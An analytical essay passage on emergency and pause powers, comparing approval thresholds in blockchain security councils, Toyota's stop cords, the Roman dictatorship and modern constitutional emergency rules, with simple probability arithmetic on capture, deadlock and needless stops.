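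More recently, TechSpot reported on a review by Kodex, a company that sells secure portals for police requests. The review found that over 80% of the companies it listed still accepted requests by email. A portal can restrict access to approved accounts and check for unusual behaviour. But according to TechSpot, a member of one hacking group says the group once sent requests through Kodex from stolen police accounts before being locked out. The group also claimed to be negotiating to rent a US deputy's access in return for removing the deputy's personal details from the internet. If an officer agreed to such a deal, checking the officer's identity would not expose the fraud.

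Forged requests succeed largely because they claim to be urgent. An employee who refuses a genuine request may contribute to a death, so most people would rather risk granting a forged one, even though it exposes a stranger who may never find out. A 48-hour delay would protect users but defeat the purpose of the route. A company can instead take a few minutes to call the police force on a number it already has, which a criminal with only a hacked mailbox cannot answer.

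### What the delay is for

In each of these attacks, the fast route removed the time in which somebody else could have objected. At Beanstalk that was the time between the vote and the transfer, at Drift the time between approval and the change of administrator, and at the technology companies the time in which a judge or a lawyer would have read the request. Not all the attackers pretended that something was urgent. The forged police requests depended on that pretense, and Beanstalk's attacker may have gained a little cover from a wartime donation, but the thieves at Drift seem to have passed their requests off as routine.

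A delay also gives users who cannot outvote an attacker time to leave. Arbitrum, one of the networks in L2BEAT's review, makes ordinary software changes wait after approval. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* states that the wait is meant to let users who dislike a change withdraw their money before it takes effect.

But a delay gives no protection if nobody is watching, or if those watching do not understand what they see, as at Beanstalk. It also hinders real rescues, because a repair that is public for two weeks before it takes effect shows thieves the flaw it is meant to fix. An organisation that wants to act immediately therefore needs some other protection, and the obvious candidate is requiring more approvals.

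### Nine of twelve

Arbitrum's Security Council has 12 elected members. According to a proposal on the voting site Tally, it used to need nine signatures to change the software immediately and seven to change it after a delay of about 13 days. A later proposal, which ChainSecurity audited, raised the lower threshold, and the current constitution requires nine signatures for both. This made the delayed route harder to capture, but members no longer need two extra signatures to skip the wait.

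Nine of twelve is still far stricter than Drift's rule. With the seven-key example's invented probabilities (5% compromised, 20% unavailable), the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Chance of capture | Chance of deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5, as at Drift | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 9 of 12, as at Arbitrum | about 4 in 10 billion | 20.5% |

The capture figure for Arbitrum is much too optimistic if one trick can fool many members at once, as happened to the signers at Bybit. Still, a higher threshold helps at Arbitrum in a way it did not at Beanstalk, where one loan supplied every vote the attacker needed. Each extra signature required at Arbitrum normally means the attacker must deceive one more person without any of the others raising the alarm.

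To keep members independent of one another, the constitution advises against electing more than three from any one organisation, because four could block every decision. A member who wants to change signing keys must wait as long as for an ordinary software change, so a thief cannot swap in a new key unnoticed.

The council used its emergency power on 20 April 2026, after thieves had taken $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO. It froze 30,766 ether on Arbitrum, worth about $71 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* reported that nine members voted in favour, exactly the minimum required. With one fewer vote, the money would have stayed with the thieves, at least for a while. One of the nine spoke of "countless hours" of debate.

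Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains how the freeze worked. The council briefly replaced the program that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send a transaction in the thief's name. It used that version to move the ether to an address that only a further governance decision can unlock, and then restored the original program. Most people who replied on Arbitrum's forum approved of the rescue. Several were uneasy that the council could move anyone's money the same way, and they asked for published rules on when it may use this method.

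Arbitrum's constitution limits emergency action to "a true security emergency" and requires a report afterwards. Its example is a critical vulnerability that threatens one of Arbitrum's own chains, whereas the Kelp thieves exploited another company's bridge, which is a link between blockchains. The council judged that the theft qualified, and most users seem to agree, but the software doesn't check whether there is an emergency, so nine members' signatures would work without one. Token holders can vote to take the power away, but this typically takes at least 42 days, during which nine members can still change the software immediately.

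## Making it easier to stop than to change

Arbitrum's council needs nine signatures even in an emergency, because with them it can rewrite the software that holds users' money. A group that could only halt the software would do less damage if it made a mistake or an attacker stole its keys, so it could reasonably act on fewer signatures.

An organisation has asymmetric thresholds if it requires fewer approvals for one kind of action, usually stopping, than for another, usually changing. Lewellen recommends that a security council be able to pause a system by simple majority but need a higher threshold to upgrade it. A stop-only power goes further, because its holders cannot make changes or start anything new. They may be able to halt a running system, or to block a change that others have approved but not yet carried out.

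### Stop cords and pause buttons

Toyota lets assembly-line workers who notice a fault pull a cord that can stop their segment of the line, though popular accounts say one worker can stop the whole factory this way. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) explains that pulling the cord sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light, while the line keeps moving to the end of the current work cycle, perhaps 5 to 30 seconds later. If a team leader arrives, helps fix the problem and pulls the cord again in that time, the line never stops. Otherwise the segment stops, and small buffers between segments keep the others running for a few minutes.

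Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, has a similar power. Its users deposit assets and borrow against collateral, and holders of its token vote on changes. According to Compound's *Governance*, the token holders appoint a Pause Guardian, an account that several people control jointly. The guardian can suspend deposits, transfers, withdrawals, the seizure of collateral from borrowers who no longer have enough, and the sale of seized collateral. It cannot set interest rates, accept a new kind of collateral or withdraw the reserves, all of which require a vote.

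A pause gives the slower approval process time to work. When two coins that Compound accepted as collateral threatened to leave it with bad debts, its risk adviser Gauntlet recommended suspending withdrawals from three markets while token holders voted on new risk settings. Token holders approved the settings and two of the markets reopened, according to The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets*.

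Aave, another lending service, had no such shortcut for one of its reserves. It needed to pause part of that reserve while responding to an incident involving Kelp DAO's rsETH token, but this required a full governance vote. *Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* proposed giving this power to the emergency group that could already pause the rest of Aave.

### The seven key holders with a pause button

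In the example of the seven key holders, letting any two make changes in an emergency raised the chance of capture from about 6 in a million to 4.4%. If any two can only pause the system, an unauthorised change still requires five compromised holders, so its probability stays near 6 in a million. The 4.4% is then the chance that an attacker with two keys pauses the system.

The disadvantage is that approvals can deadlock again. Two holders can halt a theft, but repairing the flaw that allowed it still takes five signatures, and the chance that too few holders are available is back to 14.8%. A stop-only power therefore gives the holders time but doesn't help them reach agreement.

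### How likely must the disaster be?

A holder who sees something odd has to decide whether to pause without knowing if the danger is real. Let p be the probability that it is, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the loss that a needed stop avoids, after subtracting the stop's own cost. Stopping has an expected benefit of pL and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + L)

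If C is 1 and L is 99, the threshold for stopping is 1%. A holder who stops the system whenever the chance of disaster is just over 1% makes the right decision each time, even though about 99 in 100 of those stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. An organisation that judges holders by how often their stops prove necessary will teach them to wait too long.

The same reasoning explains the high threshold for changes. If a bad change does 99 units of harm and a good one brings 1 unit of benefit, nobody should make the change unless they are at least 99% sure it is good.

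If a stop prevents the loss only 38% of the time, the success rate that Elem and Talmon found for fixed groups of key holders, L falls to about 37 and the bar rises to 2.6%, which is still low. Whether C is actually small matters much more than how often stops fail.

The argument for setting a lower threshold for stopping than for changing depends on the assumptions that people can undo a stop, that a needless stop does little harm, and that stopping gives no new power to whoever does it. Each assumption holds in some systems and fails badly in others.

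### Can people undo a stop?

Lido, a service that pools people's ether to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum, has long let a committee pause withdrawals. *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle*, a proposal to keep that power, argued that a false alarm would do limited harm because it would affect only withdrawals, and only temporarily.

Software can usually resume after a pause, but the people who depend on it may not be able to pick up where they left off. Someone whom a pause stopped from withdrawing an asset and selling it before its price fell cannot recover the difference when withdrawals reopen. A hospital that halts its record system because it suspects a hack can restart it an hour later, but by then a doctor treating an unconscious patient without those records may have given the wrong drug.

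Some stops are permanent by design. MakerDAO, which issued a dollar-linked coin, built an emergency shutdown that would have closed every position and returned the collateral to users. Elem and Talmon report that the project, now called Sky, has dropped the mechanism. They see this as an example of how hard such options are to maintain, because someone could trigger them maliciously and unwinding everything would take enormous effort.

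Blocking a change keeps everything as it was, which looks safer but leaves a flaw in place if the change was a security fix. ENS, which registers readable names for blockchain addresses, makes approved proposals wait two days before they take effect, and its Security Council can cancel them during that time. If the council wrongly cancelled a fix, token holders would have to vote on it again, and meanwhile the cancelled proposal would show attackers where the flaw was.

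### Is a needless stop cheap?

Toyota works hard to keep line stops from causing much disruption. A stopped segment restarts one position after another, like cars at a green light, and workers interrupted halfway through a task may make new mistakes. The delay before the line stops lets the team leader avoid most of these problems. Lean Blog cites a handbook in which Liker and Meier warn factories not to install cords until their lines run steadily and leaders can respond quickly.

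Blockchain designers can also limit the disruption from a stop by halting less of the system. In October 2022 the operators of BNB Chain halted the entire network to limit a theft, which also suspended business for people who had nothing to do with the theft. In Elem and Talmon's data, interventions that affected only particular accounts or functions contained incidents at least as well as broader ones, and were slightly faster at the median. A narrower stop therefore often reduces C without much effect on L.

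Their cost model treats the disruption from a pause as a single shock because a three-hour pause is not three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. This seems reasonable for a few hours. Over three weeks, however, people miss payments and move their business elsewhere, so C grows with the length of the pause. If C reaches 50 while L remains 99, the bar for pausing is 34%, and a holder with only a vague suspicion should leave the system running.

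A pause can also harm particular people. *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a post on an OpenZeppelin forum, warns that pausing is "not a harmless action" and that an adversary could time it to hurt a specific party. Compound's separate switches show how a guardian might do this without changing the software or taking money directly. If the guardian suspended deposits but not seizures while prices were falling, borrowers could not add collateral to save their loans, and others could buy the seized assets at a discount.

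### Does stopping give the stopper power?

People who can stop something valuable can charge for not stopping it. Suppose two key holders pause a payment service and refuse to restart it until its users pay them. They can't take the users' money directly, but the pause lets them demand it. An attacker who steals their keys can do the same.

Someone who can only block decisions can still steer them. If a group has three plans to choose from, a member who can block any of them can block two and leave the group with the third or nothing. At ENS in 2026, the Security Council's power to cancel malicious proposals became part of an ordinary political dispute. In June, ENS's main development company, ENS Labs, proposed moving control of the treasury to a small board. Brantly Millegan, a member of the council, called the plan a takeover by the company and promised to prepare a veto. The Defiant's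 *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal* reported that co-founder Nick Johnson then voted against renewing the council. Johnson held about half of the votes that token holders had delegated, enough to defeat the renewal.

In July the token holders approved a new council with a narrower mandate. Cancelling a proposal now takes five of eight signatures instead of four, and members may act only against specified abuses, such as theft or vote buying (ENS, 2026). Budget disputes are outside the mandate. The software still lets any five members cancel any waiting proposal, so enforcing the mandate depends on the members' agreements and on the token holders' power to remove someone who knowingly exceeds it.

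A power to stop things is most dangerous when it can stop the institution that holds its user to account. If a government suspends the legislature, ministers keep the powers they already had, but the legislature can no longer question them, refuse them money or vote them out. On paper, the power to suspend is still a stop-only power, because using it passes no law and spends no money. However likely a disaster is, the suspension does serious harm, because the legislators who would judge whether the emergency was real cannot meet.

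Software can have the same fault on a small scale. OpenZeppelin (2019) audited Compound's code and found that a malicious Pause Guardian could compete with its chosen successor for the role. Compound fixed this by letting only the administrator transfer the role, so the guardian could not interfere with its own replacement.

### When any one person can stop

Even if nobody is malicious, a group whose members can each act alone will tend to act too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. They imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone but make separate, imperfect estimates of an action's value. Any one of them can take the action, so the most optimistic estimate decides. If each person wrongly favours it with probability p, the chance that at least one of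 N people takes it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of the seven key holders has a 5% chance of wrongly pausing, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. If they all rely on the same faulty alarm, the chance is closer to 5%, but requiring a second signature would also help less.

The same problem affects vetoes. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution, so the member most pessimistic about it decides whether it passes. A group can have both versions of the problem if any member can halt its system and any member can block the restart.

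The simplest remedy is a two-person pause. The table below compares thresholds for the seven holders, using the 5% chance of a needless pause. It also uses an assumed chance that each holder notices a real danger and is free to act, which is 80% for an obvious danger and 20% for a subtle one.

| Holders needed to pause | Chance of a needless pause | Chance of missing an obvious danger | Chance of missing a subtle danger |
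|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | 0.001% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.04% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 85.2% |

For obvious dangers, such as money pouring out of an account, requiring a second signature prevents most needless pauses and adds almost no missed disasters. For subtle dangers, it makes a missed disaster almost three times as likely. With C at 1 and L at 99, the one-person pause is better if a subtle danger is real in more than about 0.7% of the cases holders have to judge. If there is time to talk, the first holder to notice a problem can explain it to a second, so the two-person rule works better in practice than these figures suggest. According to Elem and Talmon, Liqwid, another lending protocol, has both a single-signature switch for its core team to use when price data fails and a pause that needs four signatures.

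Holders can also correct for the curse themselves. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, people's estimates of an action's benefit have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Four people then do best if each acts only when their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. If the action's true value is −1, this lowers the chance that at least one of them acts from about 50% to 9%. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model and adds that when any one person can veto a project, each should instead raise their estimate of its benefit.

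This advice works only if the others have seen the same evidence. If six colleagues have examined an alarm and decided to carry on, their judgment should make the seventh hesitate. But a Toyota worker who sees a loose bolt learns nothing from the others' failure to pull the cord, because they haven't seen the bolt.

People may also hesitate too much already. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, and that a norm against it would add to the pressure. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the curse may have offset such pressures in the past. The factory evidence supports the claim that people hold back. Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. Lean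 Blog took these figures from a 2007 BBC story, which attributed the difference to long-standing mistrust between workers and managers at Ford. The plants may have differed in other ways, but it is unlikely that Ford had only a thousandth as many problems as Toyota.

Penalties therefore need to be narrow. If an organisation punishes every pause that proves needless, it will punish most of the stops that follow the C/(C + L) rule, and people will no longer report doubts. ENS's approach of removing members who knowingly exceed their mandate is more sensible because it doesn't punish honest mistakes.

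Limiting how often a committee can pause contracts also protects a system from error and malice. Lido's *CircuitBreaker* describes the arrangement that Lido adopted in 2026. A committee can pause each contract assigned to it only once, and then loses its power over that contract until a full vote restores it. The token holders set the length of the pause, initially 21 days, so a rogue committee cannot choose a longer one. An attacker with the committee's keys could still demand a ransom, but could threaten to interrupt each contract for no more than three weeks. There is little evidence of how such a committee behaves in a crisis. According to the forum proposal *CircuitBreaker*, nobody had triggered Lido's earlier pause mechanism in three years.

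### Who may restart

The restart rule determines how long a mistaken or hostile stop can last. A system may restart automatically after a fixed time, when approvals reach the ordinary threshold, or only when whoever stopped it consents.

Requiring the stopper's consent to restart turns a pause into a lasting veto. Two compromised holders can keep the system closed indefinitely by doing nothing, and each day it stays closed makes paying a ransom more attractive. Even an honest stopper may refuse to restart to avoid admitting a mistake. Constitutions have often produced emergencies that are easy to start and hard to end. Anyone drafting a stop power, including the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, has to decide whether restarting requires the stopper's consent.

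If a restart needs only the ordinary threshold, the people who stopped the system cannot block it, provided their votes are not needed to reach that threshold. Gauntlet's *Guide to Protocol Risk Controls* describes an older type of lending protocol in which the Pause Guardian can disable functions but cannot restore them. The token holders must vote to restore them, and they do not need the guardian's agreement. In Compound's newer version, either the guardian or the token holders can switch a function back on, which ends a false alarm sooner and still gives the guardian no veto over the restart.

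The ordinary threshold works much less well for restarts when the same small group can both pause the system and approve its restart. If two of the seven holders pause maliciously and then refuse to sign a restart, all five of the others must sign, and they are all available only 33% of the time. If three holders are compromised, the other four can never restart the system. The chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.4%, roughly 600 times the chance of an unauthorised change. Three compromised holders could already block any change under the five-of-seven rule, but the power to pause also lets them shut down the whole system and keep it shut.

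The group could exclude those who paused and require three of the remaining five to restart. If all five are honest, the chance that at least three are available is 94%. But a lower restart threshold also helps an attacker trying to reopen a system that honest holders have closed. The chance that three or more of those five are compromised is about 0.1%. Gearbox's *Pausable/Unpausable admin* reflects this danger, as the lending protocol gives pausing and unpausing to separate roles and treats unpausing as the more sensitive.

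Automatic expiry ends a hostile pause without anyone's agreement, provided the attacker cannot simply pause again. But the length is hard to choose. A pause that ends before the repair is ready exposes the system to the thief again. Lido calculated its 21-day limit by adding up the time its voters might need: five days for a vote, five more if the first fails for lack of turnout, at least four for a compulsory delay, and seven to investigate and prepare. According to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, its older committee could pause for only 11 days, with three of six signatures. Lido's *LIP-28* lets the same signers prolong a pause when a dispute holds up the ordinary vote, but it requires more of them to agree, because a longer pause does more harm and leaves more time to collect signatures.

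The expiry of a pause is different from the expiry of the power to pause. Balancer, a trading protocol, built some of its pools so that nobody could pause them after a fixed period. Elem and Talmon report that when thieves attacked in November 2025, this period had ended for one group of pools, and the thieves succeeded there. The team paused a newer group in time. The time limit protected users from a permanent pause power, but it applied whether or not the code was safe.

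Renewal by vote solves this only if the voters want to keep the brake. The rejected ENS renewal, avsa.eth's *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, would have let only the token holders, not the council itself, extend the council's term. But Johnson's votes were enough to defeat the renewal, which shows that a dominant voter can remove the brake by refusing to renew it. The new council took over before the old one's term ended. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* noted that Johnson had written the proposal to install the new council, held a large share of the votes that would decide the proposal, and was one of the council's eight members.

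## How constitutions start, limit and end emergency powers

States had to decide who should declare and end an emergency long before blockchain organisations did. The Roman Republic used a temporary office, the dictatorship. Republican writers later admired it, although two Roman generals had turned it into personal rule.

### The Roman dictatorship

In a crisis, the Roman Senate could ask the consuls, two chief executives who served for a year, to appoint a dictator. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes the main rules. The appointing consul could not choose himself. The dictator served a nonrenewable term of at most six months. He had wide military and police powers, including the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or launch an offensive war. He usually received a particular task, such as repelling an invasion,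 and by custom resigned when he finished it.

The Roman Senate declared the emergency, a consul chose the dictator, and the dictator used the power. The consul gave up authority to another man, unlike a doctor using break-glass access, who gains access by declaring an emergency. Ackerman argues that consuls therefore had every reason to resist appointing a dictator unless the danger was real.

About ninety men held the Roman dictatorship over three hundred years, and by Ackerman's account none stayed beyond six months. That record is a little less impressive because the Romans also appointed dictators for minor duties such as ceremonies, which gave them little power worth keeping.

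The Romans had not appointed a dictator for 120 years when Sulla, a general, captured Rome in 82 BC during a civil war. Both consuls were dead. At Sulla's prompting, a temporary official proposed a law to make him dictator, and the assembly passed it. The law set no end date and charged him with writing laws and reorganising the state. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, filled the Senate with supporters, and stripped the tribunes, who represented ordinary citizens, of most of their powers. He resigned within about three years.

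Julius Caesar went further. He held the dictatorship for eleven days in 49 BC, then received it for ten years in 46 BC and for life early in 44 BC, shortly before his assassination. Both men kept the old title and had legal backing, but they had in effect appointed themselves, and nobody else could declare their task finished.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, drew a distinction in *Dictatorship* (1921) that helps explain the change. A "commissarial" dictator receives a commission from the existing authorities and suspends parts of the constitution so that it can work again later. A "sovereign" dictator claims to act for the people and wants to replace the existing order with a new one. The early Roman dictators were commissarial. Sulla was closer to sovereign, since his task was to rewrite the rules, although he claimed to be restoring the Senate's old authority.

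The distinction is hard to apply during an emergency because both kinds of dictator may suspend the same rights, and both will say they are saving the state. Outsiders can see whether the ruler may change permanent rules and whether anyone else can end the ruler's power, even though they cannot see what the ruler intends.

### Should a constitution provide for emergencies at all?

Niccolò Machiavelli thought that a constitution should provide for emergency powers. In the *Discourses*, he argued that a republic with no lawful emergency route must either obey its laws and perish or break them to survive. He warned that officials who break the law for a good reason set an example that others will follow for bad ones. He blamed the Roman Republic's fall on long military commands, which had made some citizens too powerful, rather than on the dictatorship. He thought such men would have seized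 control under another title if the office of dictator had not existed.

Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, studied Rome and four modern democracies in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He agreed that democracies need emergency powers but set conditions for them, including that the people who will hold the powers should not decide when they start or end. In *The Law of the Exception*, Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) distinguish constitutions that contain their own emergency rules, on the Roman model, from systems in which the legislature grants special powers by ordinary statute. They observe that established democracies now mostly rely on statutes. In the United States, for example, the constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, but Congress has granted a great many by law, according to Goitein (2025) in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency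 Rule*.

The main objection to writing the powers down is that officials will use them too often. Ackerman supports written rules but warns, "If you build it, they will come." A government that would have handled a moderate crisis with ordinary criminal law may declare an emergency instead because the procedure is available. The hospital logs show that this happens easily, even among people who want no power for themselves. Machiavelli may also have underrated the value of a title. Soldiers and officials who would refuse a plainly illegal order may obey the same order from someone who holds a lawful office.

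Oren Gross, a law professor, proposed the opposite in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). He argued that officials who must break the law in an emergency should do so openly and let the public decide afterwards whether to approve or punish them. An official who risks prison has a strong reason to act only when the danger is grave, much as a Roman consul had a reason not to appoint a dictator.

Gross's best argument is that if officials simply break the law in an emergency, no court has to stretch the law to cover them and leave a precedent that outlasts the emergency. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from a designated military area. Justice Robert Jackson dissented, warning that the principle the Court had accepted would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. Tribe and Gudridge (2004) explain in *The Anti-Emergency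 Constitution* that Jackson thought the Court's approval would do more lasting damage than the army's action.

Ackerman replies that open lawlessness may be hard to stop. Officials who need the public's approval can stir up more fear to get it. The public may also approve too readily. Albert and Roznai, in *Emergency Unamendability*, note that President George W. Bush's approval rating reached 90% after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Few American juries would then have convicted an official who claimed to be preventing another attack. Officials who have used the emergency to jail their critics may also control how their actions are later judged.

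Schmitt thought the search for legal limits was mistaken. In *Political Theology* (1922) he wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that nobody can list in advance every danger or every measure it might require. The law must therefore leave somebody to decide when normal rules no longer apply, and he concluded that this person is not truly bound by them.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reach a similar conclusion about legal limits in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), but without Schmitt's hostility to democracy. They argue that legislators and judges defer to the executive in a crisis because they know less and act more slowly. They think elections and the need for credibility with the public restrain presidents more than statutes do.

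Some limits on emergency powers can work even though Schmitt was right that some dangers can't be foreseen. A constitution may be unable to define an emergency exactly, but it can require a second body to agree that one exists and set a date on which the power ends. Applying the date requires no judgment about what counts as an exception. *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* also objects that no state is ever entirely subject to one person's will, even under extreme emergency powers, because institutions, laws and informal pressures still constrain people. The political restraints that Posner and Vermeule describe also depend partly on law, since a government that can postpone elections or close newspapers has less to fear from voters.

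Historians and lawyers disagree about which side Rome supports. Kalyvas's *Dictatorship* connects dictatorship with the principle that necessity knows no law. *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law*, in New Rambler Review, discusses a book by Benjamin Straumann that treats the emergency dictator as subject to Rome's more basic constitutional rules. Those rules held for centuries, then failed against a general whose army had already taken the city. Written limits are therefore a poor defence against a military coup. But most abuses of emergency power are much less drastic, and depend on officials, courts and legislators continuing to treat the person using the power as a lawful ruler.

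### Making each extension harder

An expiry date does little to limit an emergency if the majority that declared it can keep renewing it. Israel's parliament can declare an emergency for up to a year and renew it by simple majority as often as it likes. *Permanent Emergency* (Johnson, 2026) notes that Israel has been in a state of emergency since 1948, and argues that constitutions generally give much more attention to how emergencies start than to how they end.

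Ackerman's solution is an escalating threshold, under which each extension needs a larger majority than the last:

| Stage | Who must approve | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The executive alone | One week if the legislature is sitting, two at most if it is not |
| First vote | A simple majority | Two or three months |
| Second vote | 60% | Two months |
| Third vote | 70% | Two months |
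| Every later vote | 80% | Two months |

Suppose the government holds 55 seats in a legislature of 100. It can win the first vote alone, but it needs 5 opposition votes for the second, 15 for the third and 25 for each vote after that. The 80% requirement begins to apply after about six to seven and a half months, depending on the length of the early stages. From then on, any 21 members can end the emergency by refusing to extend it.

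Ackerman had terrorist attacks in mind. He thought a government might need to detain suspects on weak evidence after an attack, partly to calm the public, and that a week in detention does much less harm than a year. The rising threshold should also moderate the government's behaviour from the start, because it will soon need votes from its opponents. Legislators who supported the emergency at first can later vote against an extension without looking weak.

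A government that needs opposition votes has a reason to hide its mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates to chair each committee, and the governing party would choose the one it found least objectionable. When the emergency ended, a similar committee would investigate and publish a report within a year.

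A government might also let an emergency lapse and declare a new one the next day, which would reset the requirement to a simple majority. Ackerman closes this loophole by lowering the threshold as gradually as it rose. If an emergency ends at the 80% stage, declaring a new one right away requires 80%. The requirement falls to 70% after two months, then to 60%, then to a simple majority.

The high threshold also lets 21 members end emergency powers that are still needed, or demand a favour in return for their votes, just as key holders could charge to restart a payment service. Ackerman expects repeated serious attacks to keep 80% of legislators in agreement, but grants that no legal structure will protect civil liberties if attacks become too frequent. Nor does the threshold constrain a party that holds more than 80% of the seats.

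Tribe and Gudridge object mainly to what a government could do during the emergency. They find it unclear whether Ackerman would allow only preventive detention or a much longer list of measures, and who would choose from that list. They also reject setting aside much of ordinary constitutional law for a fixed period, even with compensation for people wrongly detained and a ban on torture. Ackerman hopes that a separate set of emergency rules will keep bad precedents out of normal law. Tribe and Gudridge call this "constitutional amnesia" and argue that courts also learn from remembering how they once justified a wrong.

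Their criticism does little to weaken the case for Ackerman's rising majorities, which a constitution could combine with a short list of permitted measures and full access to the courts.

Section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution allows a state of emergency only when the life of the nation is threatened, such as by war, insurrection or a natural disaster, and the emergency is necessary to restore peace and order. It lasts no more than 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and each later one needs 60%. No extension can last more than three months, and the Assembly must hold a public debate before each vote.

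Section 37 also lets any competent court decide whether a declaration was valid, so the government does not have the final say on whether an emergency exists. Some rights, including the rights to life and human dignity, remain protected throughout the emergency. If anyone is held without trial, a court must review the detention within ten days.

The 60% requirement is much weaker than Ackerman's 80%. The African National Congress held more than 60% of the Assembly's seats from the adoption of the constitution until 2019, so it could have extended an emergency repeatedly without any opposition votes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government took an easier route than section 37 and declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute. A minister extended it a month at a time, with no vote in the Assembly, for just over two years. A state of disaster does not allow the government to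 suspend rights as a state of emergency can, but it did allow the government to impose lockdowns and curfews.

### One person to start, two-thirds to stop

The National Emergencies Act, which the US Congress passed in 1976, was supposed to make emergencies end. A Senate committee studying how to terminate an emergency that dated from 1950 had discovered that four emergencies were in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The Act ended the powers that came from those declarations and set rules for new ones.

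Under the US National Emergencies Act, reproduced in GovInfo's *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, the president may declare an emergency alone, which activates special powers that Congress has placed in other laws. The Act doesn't define an emergency. A declaration expires after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress.

Congress could originally overrule the president by concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. Any member could use a fast procedure to bring one to a vote, according to the Niskanen Center's testimony on the Act.

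In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about deportation, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot override executive decisions in this way. Congressional action with the force of law must pass both houses and go to the president, who can veto it. In 1985, Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which follows that procedure, but left the president's power to declare emergencies unchanged.

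A president who has declared an emergency will usually veto a resolution to end it, so Congress in effect needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to succeed. If everyone votes, just over a third of either house (34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives) can keep the emergency going indefinitely. Under Ackerman's plan, just over a fifth of legislators could eventually end an emergency. In South Korea, a majority of the legislature can require the president to lift martial law.

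President Trump tested the rule in February 2019 by declaring an emergency to spend billions of dollars more on border barriers than Congress had approved. Both houses voted to end the emergency. BloombergQuint's *Trump's Border Emergency Survives as Veto Override Falls Short* reported that 13 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate joined the Democrats. Under the original Act, those votes would have ended the emergency. Trump vetoed the resolution on 15 March, and on 26 March the House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto. AP (2019) reported that this majority, 58% of the votes, was 38 votes short of two-thirds.

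By early 2025, members of Congress had submitted 16 resolutions to terminate emergencies, but only one had become law, which President Biden signed in 2023 to end the Covid-19 emergency. The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on each continuing emergency, but Congress treats this as optional. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of any such meeting from 1980 until the mid-2000s, when a resolution was introduced in the House.

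Emergencies have therefore accumulated. In *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, published in Notice & Comment, the law professor Elena Chachko counts 54 in force, up from 30 in 2013. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Many are the legal basis for sanctions that Congress may want to continue, so the total overstates how many it would end if it could. Presidents have also begun to use emergencies for domestic policy. Almost all declarations before 2010 concerned traditional foreign affairs, but 13 in the past five years have dealt wholly or partly with domestic matters, such as immigration and supply chains.

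The courts have recently imposed limits that Congress could not. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then set tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that this law does not authorise tariffs. They reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that Congress uses clear words and sets limits when it delegates that power.

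In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government's reading would have let a president impose unlimited tariffs by declaring an emergency. Under that reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could have stopped the tariffs, and the government argued that no court could review the declaration. Roberts also quoted Justice Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies."

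After the ruling, the customs agency expected to refund about $166 billion, according to Chachko. The ruling is evidence against the view that law cannot restrain an executive that claims an emergency. It is weaker evidence against Schmitt, or against Posner and Vermeule, because trade deficits had existed for decades and the justices had months to decide. Stronger evidence would be a court refusing a president's demand in the week after an attack.

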